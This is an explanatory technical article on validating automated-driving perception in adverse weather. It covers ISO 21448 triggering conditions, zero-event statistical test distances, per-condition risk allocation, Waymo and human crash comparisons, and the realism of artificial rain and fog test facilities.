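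Becker and colleagues ran no simulations or tests, and they warn that a real system needs its own analysis. They also found no clear guidance on how detailed an entry should be. An entry such as "bad weather weakens the camera" is too broad to test, but splitting it into specific cases produces an almost endless list.

### Working forward from the sensor

An engineer can also look for triggering conditions by tracing the signal from the sensor to the recognition software. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes how a physical condition leads to a recognition error. When the sun is behind a pedestrian, the camera receives a poor signal and produces an image with unsuitable brightness or contrast. The pedestrian's features are missing from the image, so the software fails to recognise a person.

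For lidar, the engineer checks what happens to the laser light on its way from the sensor to an object and back. In rain, droplets on the sensor cover can bend the beam as it leaves and returns, drops in the air can weaken and scatter it, and a wet surface can reflect it differently.

Sometimes the sensor signal is good but the object looks unfamiliar. An umbrella may hide a pedestrian's head, so rain can cause a recognition error even when it doesn't degrade the signal. Physics is less useful here, and Xing and colleagues accept that a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm is impractical.

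Their ontology, a structured vocabulary of things and the relations between them, makes the search more systematic. It works as follows.

1. List the objects the car must respond to, such as pedestrians, those it should ignore, such as leaves, and changes to the whole scene, such as rain or darkness.
2. List the stages of perception for each sensor.
3. Cross the properties of each source with each stage, assume a bad case, and mark how strongly it would help or harm perception.
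4. Turn the harmful pairings into plain descriptions, such as "water droplets cover the lidar".
5. Rank these by probability and by how critical the resulting error would be, with four classes for each.

Xing and colleagues applied this to their own Level 3 road sweeper, which had one camera and two lidars. They identified 87 potential triggering conditions from seven sources, including rain and illumination. They staged 20 of these on a campus road, and 15 changed the sweeper's behaviour. Of those 15, two nearly caused collisions, six led to risky manoeuvres, five made the sweeper hesitate before braking for a pedestrian, and two caused no hazard.

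Water droplets on the lidar caused one of the near-collisions, and the safety driver had to intervene. This danger could arise within the sweeper's ODD, which included light rain in daytime. Strong sunlight behind a pedestrian at nightfall stopped the camera from recognising the person. The lidar still detected something, but the software treated it as a static obstacle, so the sweeper tried to drive around the pedestrian instead of stopping. An umbrella and droplets on the camera each caused hesitation, while a street lamp behind a pedestrian had no reported effect.

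The 75 per cent success rate does not apply to the other 67 conditions, because the team chose 20 that it considered typical. The sweeper was also slow and did not combine its camera and lidar data, so a faster car that combines the two might react differently. Another team would need numbers in the descriptions to repeat the tests, because "water droplets" could mean a light mist or a soaked cover.

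Hardware testing can begin before a vehicle is finished. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) applied a triggering-condition analysis to a collision avoidance function on a mobile hardware-in-the-loop platform, which connects real components to a simulation.

### Looking for surprises in recorded data

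*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) uses recorded errors to find conditions that experts left out. Experts first draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each link. The researchers then fill in the probabilities from driving data and use a statistical test to pick out relevant scenes, such as those that fit the network poorly. Experts study these scenes, suggest other possible causes of the errors, add them to the network and test again.

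Suppose the network predicts that a lidar system will miss 2 per cent of vehicles in one kind of scene, but the lidar misses 8 out of 100. If the prediction were right and the misses were independent, the chance of 8 or more misses would be about 1 in 1,000. That kind of scene deserves a closer look, although someone who checks 10,000 kinds of scene should expect around nine such results by chance.

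*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), a doctoral thesis with Bosch, applied the approach to real lidar data. The first network included weather, reflections and vehicles partly hidden or cut off at the edge of view. The search added traffic density as a triggering condition. Some unusual scenes had more mundane explanations, including cars loaded on a trailer and errors in the human labels.

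Adee also compared missed vehicles in rain and in sunshine, but these categories are too broad to isolate low sun on a wet road. If the data don't record sun angle, an expert has to notice the glare in the flagged scenes. Adee lists rare events and the supply of labelled data among the method's limitations. Both are serious for weather, because the method can't find a surprise about freezing fog in a dataset that has no freezing fog.

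### Ranking weather in simulation

In a simulator, an engineer can create freezing fog on demand and change one setting at a time. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, February 2026) reports tests of this kind at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) while five image-recognition models tried to detect the sign. The models passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road.

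The team varied cloud, rain, fog, the sun's compass direction and its altitude, with three levels of each. With four levels of obstruction in front of the sign, this gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction. Of the five weather settings, fog density and sun altitude had the most influence, and dense fog in darkness was especially difficult.

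The sun result is mainly about darkness. In the first set, the sun was either 10° below the horizon or 23° or 57° above it, so the car never faced a sun just above the road. The second set included lower sun angles, but in the case that the study describes as severe glare, the sun was also 10° below the horizon. So although the ranking puts sun altitude near the top, it is weak evidence about glare.

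The rain result may be too favourable because the study based its pass mark on the dry stopping distance, even in rain. By the study's formula, the car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 on wet, so a model could pass in the rain by detecting the sign at about half the distance the car needs to stop.

When an ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather, the models reached the required confidence only within 13.55 metres. Cloud, rain, fog and darkness together reduced this to 11 or 12 metres, so the ambulance caused most of the loss in distance. Weather made a larger difference to a sign with altered colours and texture. At the stopping distance, average confidence was about 0.40 in clear weather with a high sun, but 0.02 in dense fog with the sun at 10°.

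The five models were trained on a general image collection, so their weaknesses may differ from those of a production car. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather effects. They also drove a real car towards a stop sign twice, but in both runs the difficulty was a person partly blocking the sign, so the runs don't confirm the fog or sun results. A corruption benchmark, which adds artificial fog or rain to ordinary images, could provide a similar first screen with fewer resources.

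Newer tools automate the search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that writes scenario layouts, runs them in a simulator and flags those in which the vehicle breaks a safety limit. The layouts use symbolic coordinates, which represent clutter and narrow passages better than glare.

### When conditions combine

Adee notes that the older methods mentioned in ISO 21448 make assumptions that may not hold. Failure mode and effects analysis considers one failure at a time, while fault tree analysis assumes that basic events are independent. Weather fits neither assumption well, because a rain shower brings a wet road, spray and a darker sky at the same time.

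Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Four factors with three levels each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists 21 driving behaviours, eight of them for highways, such as changing lanes or responding to a vehicle that cuts in. Testing those eight in all 81 combinations would take 648 runs, even without varying speed or traffic.

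Pairwise coverage reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of levels from different factors appears in at least one test. Four factors with three levels each give 54 such pairs, and nine tests can cover them all.

| Test | Fog | Light | Road | Windscreen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | High sun | Dry | Clean |
| 2 | None | Low sun ahead | Wet | Droplets |
| 3 | None | Night | Standing water | Dirty |
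| 4 | Thin | High sun | Wet | Dirty |
| 5 | Thin | Low sun ahead | Standing water | Clean |
| 6 | Thin | Night | Dry | Droplets |
| 7 | Dense | High sun | Standing water | Droplets |
| 8 | Dense | Low sun ahead | Dry | Dirty |
| 9 | Dense | Night | Wet | Clean |

The same approach would cover every pair in the 972-scenario study with fewer than 20 tests. However, it can miss a problem that needs three conditions at once. Test 2, for example, has low sun on a wet road, but no test combines these with a dirty windscreen. The nine tests include only 36 of the 108 possible triples, and covering all 108 takes 27 tests.

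The choice of levels matters as much as the number of tests. If "low sun" means 20° in every test, even full pairwise coverage can't show how the system behaves at 5°. Coverage also doesn't measure risk, because it counts common and very rare pairs equally. Shinde and colleagues describe combinatorial coverage as a tractable proxy, and cite earlier work by Amersbach and Winner on the gap between the number of scenarios needed statistically and the number computers can feasibly run.

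### Why a list can't prove itself complete

The main objection to all this work is that experts can't list a condition none of them has imagined, and the finished list doesn't show that it is missing. An ontology can generate every pairing of its terms, but it is limited to the terms people chose. Even the data-driven method relies on experts to explain the unusual scenes.

The two public analyses of Level 3 vehicles cover different conditions. Black ice appears only in Becker and colleagues' triggering events, and an umbrella only among the 20 conditions that Xing and colleagues tested. Differences between the vehicles justify some of this, but a highway system may also encounter someone with an umbrella beside a broken-down car.

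Missing requirements are harder still to find. *Risk Management Core* (2023) argues that ISO 21448 gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for identifying insufficiencies of specification. In the low-sun example, an engineer could measure the camera's range in glare without noticing that the specification had no rule linking speed to sun angle.

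ISO 21448 does not require a complete list of triggering conditions. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the safety argument is based on proof that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. Statistical evidence from driving can support the second claim, and discoveries after release reopen the analysis.

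This is a reasonable answer, since the experts Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that developers would probably never find every unknown, unsafe scenario. But it makes the safety argument depend on the weather the test cars encountered. A fleet that spends a year in a desert may record very few surprises, but its developer will have learned nothing about how the system behaves in slush.

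## Setting a risk target and calculating how much driving would prove it

A developer must decide what "rare enough" means before it can use statistics to show that undiscovered weather problems are rare enough. ISO 21448 calls this limit the acceptance criterion, for example one injury per 10 million kilometres. The developer then sets a validation target, which is the test result needed to support the criterion, such as a set distance driven without a particular event.

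### Choosing the acceptance criterion

A developer can compare the car with human drivers or an existing system, or adopt a fixed ceiling on risk. For the human comparison, the 2021 draft of ISO 21448 gives the example of one accident per X kilometres, with X taken from traffic statistics. Such averages include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, as Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) refers instead to a competent human driver, which is a stricter standard.

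An average over all weather is also a poor measure of risk in heavy rain. For driving in heavy rain, the developer could require the car to match either human drivers' crash rate in those conditions or their average across all weather. The second requirement is stricter if people crash more often in heavy rain.

A comparison with an existing system follows the French principle GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good as the one it replaces. The 2021 draft also allows a comparison with something drivers already cope with. For example, a developer might limit a lane keeping system's mistaken steering so that it pushes the car sideways no harder than a gust of wind would.

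Aviation sets fixed limits on risk. Putze and colleagues cite its limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. For a car averaging 50 km/h, that would be fewer than one per 50 billion kilometres.

ISO lists further principles, including a positive risk balance, which requires a system to prevent more harm than it causes. In one ISO example, automatic emergency braking must not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, read this as a positive risk balance. They add that the comparison is cautious because most false braking does not cause a crash, but also generous because the system can't prevent every rear-end collision.

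ISO leaves most of these choices to the developer. Putze and colleagues point out that its clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy don't require numbers, so a developer may evaluate all risks qualitatively. A developer who does use numbers chooses the benchmark, the test method and the confidence level. The standard does require any safety factor to be at least 1. It also requires that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users, which limits how far a developer can rely on a low average risk.

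### The zero-event bound

Suppose hazardous events happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of R per kilometre. A car that drives n kilometres then has Rn events on average. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of such events, the probability of having none is

P(0) = e^(−Rn)

If the cars have driven n kilometres without an event, the 95 per cent upper limit on R is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

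e^(−Rn) = 0.05, so R = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

Rearranging the formula gives the validation target. To show that the rate is below a limit of A events per kilometre, the cars must drive about 3/A kilometres without an event.

At 95 per cent confidence, a system whose true rate is at or above the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. A pass does not mean that the system is 95 per cent likely to be below the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely different rates were thought to be before the test.

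### Six hundred million kilometres for heavy rain

Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is one hazardous event per million kilometres in heavy rain, and that heavy rain makes up 0.5 per cent of driving. The cars need 3 million event-free kilometres in heavy rain. If they drive without regard to the weather, they need 3 million / 0.005 = 600 million kilometres in total.

A test plan can also allow for one event, in which case the distance has to satisfy

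e^(−An) (1 + An) = 0.05

This gives An ≈ 4.74, so the cars need to drive 4.74 million kilometres in heavy rain, or about 950 million overall. The table shows how these distances, in millions of kilometres, change with the confidence level.

| Confidence | Heavy rain, no events | All driving, no events | Heavy rain, one event | All driving, one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1.0 | 200 | 2.1 | 430 |
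| 95% | 3.0 | 600 | 4.7 | 950 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 920 | 6.6 | 1,330 |

Betschinske and colleagues put the confidence in ISO's braking example at 67 per cent, but the factor of 4.6 that they give for moving to 99 per cent corresponds to 63 per cent. At 63 per cent confidence, a developer would need only a third of the distance required for 95 per cent, but a barely unacceptable system would pass more than one time in three.

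By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 437 million kilometres (271.3 million miles) in several US cities with nobody at the wheel. That is still short of 600 million kilometres, and 59 per cent of it was in Phoenix and Los Angeles, where a smaller share of driving is probably in heavy rain than in a wetter city.

A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, suggests that Level 3 needs about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. Betschinske and colleagues object that applying the Level 2 calculation to higher levels of automation gives test distances too long to be feasible.

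A system that is safer than required can still fail the zero-event test. A car with half the permitted event rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing the 3 million kilometres without an event, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate would fail about one time in four.

A developer who planned for no events and then sees one can't simply extend the test to 4.74 million kilometres, because the second chance would raise a borderline system's probability of passing from 5 to 7.6 per cent. Betschinske and colleagues therefore count the test as failed and require a new one, after changes to the system if the event was serious enough. Sequential tests, which set rules in advance for when to stop or continue, avoid this problem but rarely reduce the minimum distance. At 99 per cent confidence, the standard version's minimum distance is shorter than the zero-event distance only if the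 developer accepts more than about a 92 per cent chance of rejecting a system that meets the stricter design target.

Weather also makes the assumption that events are independent less reliable. If 1,000 cars each drive 50 kilometres through the same storm, they record 50,000 kilometres of heavy rain but sample only one storm. A problem that depends on wind direction or raindrop size could affect many of the cars or none of them.

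### Adding up risk across conditions

The worked example counts hazardous events, in which the car behaves dangerously and something is in the way. A developer who starts from injuries needs three more factors. In the formula that Betschinske and colleagues take from ISO, the permitted rate of harm is

A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

R_HB is the rate of hazardous behaviour, such as failing to slow down in heavy rain. P(E|HB) is the chance that this behaviour occurs in a situation where it can cause harm, such as when a car is stopped in the lane. P(C|E) is the chance that nobody can then avoid the collision. P(S|C) is the chance that the collision is severe enough to count.

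Suppose these probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. One hazardous event per million kilometres then corresponds to one injury per 10 million. Because only one in ten hazardous behaviours meets an obstacle, the developer can permit ten hazardous behaviours per million kilometres. Proving that rate takes 300,000 kilometres of driving in heavy rain, a tenth of the earlier figure. But engineers then have to identify every time the car drove too fast on an empty road, without crash reports to help them find these cases.

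Putze and colleagues criticise this formula because it considers only one hazardous behaviour and treats the probabilities as independent of the system, even though a car that drives only in traffic jams, for example, will almost always have a vehicle ahead. They propose adding up the risk over every known combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. The table shows a simplified version by weather, with illustrative values.

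| Condition | Share of driving | Hazardous behaviours per million km in that condition | Share of these that injure someone | Injuries per billion km of all driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and dry | 90% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.9 |
| Rain | 9% | 1 | 2% | 1.8 |
| Fog | 1% | 20 | 5% | 10.0 |

This car averages 0.38 hazardous behaviours per million kilometres, well within a limit of one, but its rate in fog is 20. Only 1 per cent of the driving is in fog, but 79 per cent of the injuries happen there. The share of hazardous behaviours that injure someone also varies with the weather, because other drivers have less time to react in fog. A developer who applied the dry-road share of 1 per cent to all conditions would calculate 3.8 injuries per billion kilometres instead of 12.7.

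*Safe2Drive* (2026) found large differences of this kind in simulation. On stormy nights, a camera-only driving model hit fixed parts of the scene on 16 of 33 routes, while a model that also had radar and lidar did so on 7. The study found that weather changed both the number of errors and which kinds were most common, so even a separate crash rate for each condition may combine different problems.

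Setting a limit for each condition prevents a good average from hiding poor performance in fog, but the limits depend on how the developer divides the total permitted risk. Suppose the limit is one hazardous event per million kilometres across all driving, and the developer allots a tenth of it to heavy rain. Since heavy rain makes up 0.5 per cent of driving, the permitted rate during heavy rain is 20 events per million kilometres. The test then takes 30 million kilometres of unselected driving, rather than the 600 million needed if the one-per-million limit applied in heavy rain too. However, the permitted risk for people in heavy rain is 20 times the average limit. ISO's rule about specific road users is an argument against such an allocation when the danger is known.

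### What crash data reveal about rain and darkness

Weighting risk by condition requires knowing how many miles people and automated cars each drive in each condition. Waymo (2023) lists weather and hours of operation among the factors that a fair comparison between automated vehicles must account for. Usable mileage figures exist for time of day but are much harder to find for weather.

Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same areas and years. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68 per cent below the human rate of 4.06. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 2 (3 per cent) were on wet roads, compared with 5 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Darkness accounted for 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes and 27 per cent of human drivers'. Teoh and colleagues warn against treating these shares as risks, because they had no data on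 how many miles were driven in wet or dark conditions.

Waymo's crash rate on wet roads can't be calculated from its two wet-road crashes without knowing how many of its miles were on wet roads. If 2 per cent were, the rate was 2 crashes per million miles, which is worse than Waymo's average. If 10 per cent were, the rate was 0.4, which is much better. Chance adds uncertainty, since 2 crashes out of 64 are compatible with a true wet-road share of crashes anywhere from 0.4 to 11 per cent.

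Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo combined traffic counts with crash records in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. They found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. Overnight driving makes up only about 1.5 per cent of human mileage, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. The crash rates don't isolate the effect of darkness, because tired and drunk drivers are also more common at night.

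Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would have crashed at 1.41 to 1.71 times the rate of the overall population. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with any injury was 82 per cent lower than this adjusted benchmark. Since matching by place and hour changes the benchmark this much, matching by rain or fog might too.

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) estimated that an automated vehicle's odds of crashing were 0.335 times a human driver's in rain but 5.25 times at dawn or dusk, which would fit a weakness in low sun. The raw data point the other way in both cases. Rain featured in 11 per cent of the automated and assisted vehicles' crashes and 5 per cent of the human drivers', while dawn or dusk featured in 3.5 and 4.9 per cent. The results therefore depend heavily on how the study matched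 the crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) also notes that that study's data include driver assistance as well as ADS vehicles.

Jang compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so can include every operator that files federal reports. But crash rates can't be calculated from the mix alone. If an operator halves its dry-road crashes and changes nothing else, wet-road crashes make up a larger share of the total even though the risk on wet roads hasn't changed. Breaking the reports down by lighting is also imprecise, because the language model Jang used to read the crash narratives matched the recorded lighting only 86 per cent of the time.

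*SAVeD* (2025) found that vehicles with driver assistance in crash videos from social media were more often at fault in rain, in snow and on unlit roads. But people choose which videos to post, and the videos don't include uneventful driving.

### Ways to need less driving

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the required test distance and found none that was both widely accepted and fully worked out. None could completely replace driving on real roads, and each adds an assumption that the developer has to defend.

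If test drivers use forecasts to seek out heavy rain until it makes up 10 per cent of their driving, the distance required in the example falls from 600 million to 30 million kilometres. This assumes that the rain they find resembles the rain customers will meet, on similar roads and at similar hours. It is safer to leave out conditions in which the system is certain to be switched off, but this relies on the system recognising them.

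A developer who tests in rain more often than the car will normally meet it can correct the overall event rate by weighting each event, a method called importance sampling. If heavy rain makes up 0.5 per cent of normal driving and 10 per cent of test driving, each event in heavy rain counts as 0.05 and each event outside it as about 1.11. If heavy rain actually makes up 1 per cent of normal driving, the first weight should be 0.1. The method assumes that the developer knows these frequencies and has included every factor that matters. Betschinske and colleagues found no published use of it for road testing of this kind.

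Bayesian statistics combines new test results with an earlier belief about the rate, called a prior. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives the same requirement of 3 million kilometres as before. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on rates near zero, reduces the requirement to 1.92 million kilometres through the choice of prior alone. A developer can also base a prior on data from an earlier vehicle, assuming the new one behaves the same way. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a flat prior until there is an accepted method for including such evidence.

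**Extreme-value methods** estimate collision rates from near misses, which are more common than crashes. Engineers measure how close the car comes to other road users, fit a curve to the closest cases and extend it to contact. In work by Åsljung and colleagues that the review describes, this gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving, but the results depended strongly on the measure of closeness. The method also assumes that crashes develop in the same way as near misses, which may not hold for glare. If glare makes the camera miss a stopped car completely, a vehicle with a normal record can hit that car without a series of increasingly close calls beforehand.

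A developer can measure separately how often a danger arises and how often the car mishandles it. Suppose road data show that a car in heavy rain meets a stopped vehicle at most once every 10,000 kilometres. To stay below one hazardous event per million kilometres, the car may mishandle at most 1 per cent of these encounters. About 300 encounters without a failure would show this at 95 per cent confidence. If the road data also have 95 per cent confidence, the combined result has at least 90 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent takes about 370 encounters without a failure, and road data with 97.5 per cent confidence. This requires far less driving than measuring the rate of hazardous events directly. However, 370 repeats of one test on one wet track would not count as independent encounters, and staged rain has to affect the sensors as real rain does.

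**Redundancy.** If a camera and a radar each miss one object in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss only one object in a million. But weather can cause both to fail together. Suppose 0.5 per cent of all objects are encountered in heavy rain, and every miss happens there. Each sensor then misses 20 per cent of the objects in heavy rain. Even if their errors in the rain are independent, both miss 4 per cent of those objects. That is one in 5,000 of all objects, or 200 times the first estimate.

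Full simulation can estimate a crash rate without road mileage. *TeraSim* (2025) calculated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, from about 6,000 test runs. But the simulator gave the planning software perfect information about its surroundings, so the result excludes any effect of rain or darkness on the sensors.

### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same during the test. If 1,000 cars each drive 100,000 kilometres a year and receive new software every month, each version covers about 8.3 million kilometres. Roughly 42,000 of those are in heavy rain, which is 1.4 per cent of the 3 million required. Adding up the distances driven by different versions assumes that no update made the car worse in rain, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes can shift a system's behaviour significantly.

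Developers can reuse some of the earlier mileage as evidence by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software. This works best for false alarms, where engineers only need to know whether the new version would have braked without reason. It is less reliable for a car that drives itself, because if the new software would have slowed down earlier in the rain, the recording no longer shows what the sensors would have detected next.

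Replay also requires the same hardware. Changing a sensor's resolution or mounting position can alter what it detects, and so can the vibration of a different vehicle. A camera mounted lower on the car may collect more spray, so recordings from the old position would not show how often spray blocks its view. Betschinske and colleagues found no scientifically validated method for converting old recordings to new hardware, so changing sensors still requires new driving.

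## Testing in natural, artificial and simulated weather

A developer can test a car in natural weather on public roads, in artificial rain or fog on a track or in a chamber, or in a simulator. Natural weather is the most realistic but the hardest to control. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* that nobody can schedule a cloudburst or repeat one with the same traffic. A simulator can repeat a storm exactly, thousands of times, but it includes only the effects that its programmers modelled. A rain rig or fog chamber exposes real sensors to water at a time the engineer chooses, though only over a short distance.

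Danger also limits what a road test can include. Under the UN rules for Level 2 systems, published on EUR-Lex, the approval authority chooses the time of day and the conditions. The tests must approach the system's limits, for example through changes in visibility, but they cannot include safety-critical scenarios. Engineers therefore need a dummy vehicle and a closed track to see how a car reacts to a stopped vehicle in fog.

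| Triggering condition | Public road | Track or chamber | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | Real drops, spray and puddles, at unpredictable times | A chosen rate, but uneven and over a short distance | Any rate, with simplified drops and splashes |
| Dense fog | Rare, and can change within minutes | A chosen density, but the chamber's length limits the range | Any density and distance, if the model of scattering is right |
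| Low sun on a wet road | Needs a clear sky soon after rain | Easy on an outdoor track that engineers can wet | Any sun angle, but reflections inside the lens are hard to model |
| Spray from a lorry | Common on wet motorways | Needs a long wet track and a lorry | Needs a model of tyres, water and airflow |
| Snow and ice | Seasonal | A cold chamber for sensors, a winter track for braking | Grip is easy to set, ice building up on a sensor is not |
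| Darkness and headlights | Available every night | Easy to stage | Depends on how well the camera model handles noise and dazzle |

Low sun is one of the cheaper conditions to test in natural light. A team can book an east–west track for the hour before sunset, wet the surface with a water tanker and repeat the test on the next clear evening.

### What a rain rig delivers

Japan's Jtown test site offers rain at 30, 50 and 80 mm/h, along with fog, artificial sunlight and street lamps. CARISSMA, a research centre in Ingolstadt, Germany, has an outdoor rain rig that reaches about 104 mm/h. In France, the public institute Cerema runs PAVIN, which produces fog and rain in an enclosed space.

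These rates are settings, and the actual rainfall can differ from them. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from ROADVIEW, a European research project, at two of the sites.

| Rig | Setting (mm/h) | Measured (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
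| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

A developer who relied on the rain setting at CARISSMA could claim to have tested up to 50 mm/h, the top of the "heavy" class in PAS 1883, when the rain averaged only 31 mm/h. A single correction factor would not fix this, because the error changes with the setting and the rig.

### Drop size and speed

Even an accurate rate doesn't determine how much the rain weakens a lidar's beam. The rate measures the volume of water that lands, whereas the loss of light depends on the combined cross-section of the drops in the air. If every cubic metre holds N drops of diameter D, falling at speed v, the rate is

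R = N × (πD³ / 6) × v

The cross-section per cubic metre is N × πD² / 4. Substituting for N gives

loss of light ∝ R / (D × v)

A raindrop 2 mm across falls at about 6.5 m/s, and one 0.5 mm across falls at about 2 m/s. At the same rainfall rate in mm/h, the smaller drops block about 13 times as much light.

Rain nozzles can produce too many small drops, and large ones may not have time to reach terminal speed. A 4 mm drop released from rest 3 metres up lands at roughly three-quarters of its terminal speed. Slower drops stay in the air longer, so at the same rainfall rate there are more of them in the sensor's field of view.

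Montalban and colleagues, cited by Xia and colleagues, found that a lidar received fewer points from a target as artificial rain became heavier, but recovered some of them at 120 mm/h. The nozzle arrangement had changed between settings, which altered the drops' size and spatial distribution and may explain the recovery.

### From nominal to equivalent rainfall

Xia and colleagues, at Tongji and Tsinghua universities in China, propose describing artificial rain by the natural rain it most resembles along the line of a test. They tried this on the "drizzle" setting of a single-lane rig with overhead nozzles.

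1. They measured the rain at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long, under three nozzles. Their instrument, a laser disdrometer, counts drops in 32 classes of size and 32 of speed.
2. They compared the counts at each point with natural rain of the same rate, using more than 10,000 one-minute samples from a year in Zhengzhou. Each point received a realism score, on which 1 would be a perfect match. The score falls if the artificial rain contains combinations of size and speed that are missing from natural rain, or if the numbers of drops differ greatly.
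3. They averaged the rate along each lengthwise path, giving more weight to the realistic points.
4. They calculated an uncertainty band from the variation along the path. They widened it if the drops were unrealistic, and again if a lidar's view of a dummy 20 metres away differed from recordings in natural rain.

With R for the rate at each point and w for its realism score, the equivalent rate is

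R_eq = Σ(wR) / Σw

Suppose a path has two points, one with 10 mm/h and a score of 0.6, the other with 20 mm/h and a score of 0.2. The plain average is 15 mm/h, but the equivalent rate is 12.5 mm/h.

The rig's results at its single setting were as follows, in mm/h.

| Path | Plain average | Equivalent rate | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
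| III | 15.2 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

Under the PAS 1883 classes, this "drizzle" is heavy rain on five of the six paths and moderate rain on the other. Paths IV and V are about half a metre apart, so a small shift in the car's position could nearly halve the rain in front of a sensor.

The lidar check changed which paths looked suitable. Path V had the most realistic drops, but the lidar received more points from the dummy there than in natural rain, so a test on that path would probably be too easy. On Paths II and III, the lidar results were near or below the bottom of the natural range, so a sensor that failed there could still cope with real rain of the same rate. Xia and colleagues recommend Paths IV and VI.

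The same two paths had already come out best on simpler measures of how evenly the rain fell, so the main gain from the new method is a better label for the rain. The ±0.31 for Path IV is easy to misread because it is the uncertainty of the average rate, while the rate at individual points varied by about 1.9 mm/h (one standard deviation). The stated uncertainties also depend on correction factors that the team chose, and the rain data for Path VI were interpolated from its neighbours.

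The results cover one setting on one rig and one type of sensor. The reference data stop at 20 mm/h, so they can't show whether Jtown's lowest setting resembles natural rain. The mapped area is also much shorter than the 20 metres to the dummy. A beam crossing several groups of nozzles would meet the same rain pattern each time only if all the groups behaved alike.

### Why a short chamber can't test long range

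Length matters even more in fog, because light decays exponentially with distance. When the meteorological optical range (MOR) is 100 metres, about 9 per cent of a beam remains after 80 metres. The operators of a chamber with room for only 30 metres of fog could produce the same loss by thickening the fog until the MOR fell to 37.5 metres.

The test would still differ from a real one at 80 metres. A car at 30 metres covers about seven times as many pixels in the camera's image as one at 80 metres and, ignoring the fog, returns about seven times as much light to a lidar, so it is easier to detect. The thicker fog makes detection harder because it scatters more laser and headlamp light back from just in front of the test vehicle. These errors won't generally cancel out, and their balance differs between a camera and a lidar.

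A short chamber is better suited to testing effects close to the sensor, such as backscatter or droplets on its cover. It can also provide measurements for checking a simulator, which can then place the same target further away.

### Standards for testing sensors

ISO is working on a common method for testing lidars, but in clear air. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test method for automotive lidar* (2026), a draft of the future ISO 13228, describes a range test with a flat target that reflects 10 per cent of the light. Engineers move the target away in steps and record what share of the expected points the lidar detects at each distance. Visibility must exceed 20 km during the test, whereas fog with a meteorological optical range (MOR) of 100 metres dims light 200 times as fast as air at that limit.

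The draft includes a test of interference from an external light source, which is relevant to low sun, but lists no tests for rain or fog. It also doesn't specify the detection rate that defines the lidar's range, so one manufacturer could report the distance at which the lidar detects 90 per cent of the points and another the distance at which it detects 50 per cent, as long as both document their choice. ISO closed voting on the draft on 2 June 2026.

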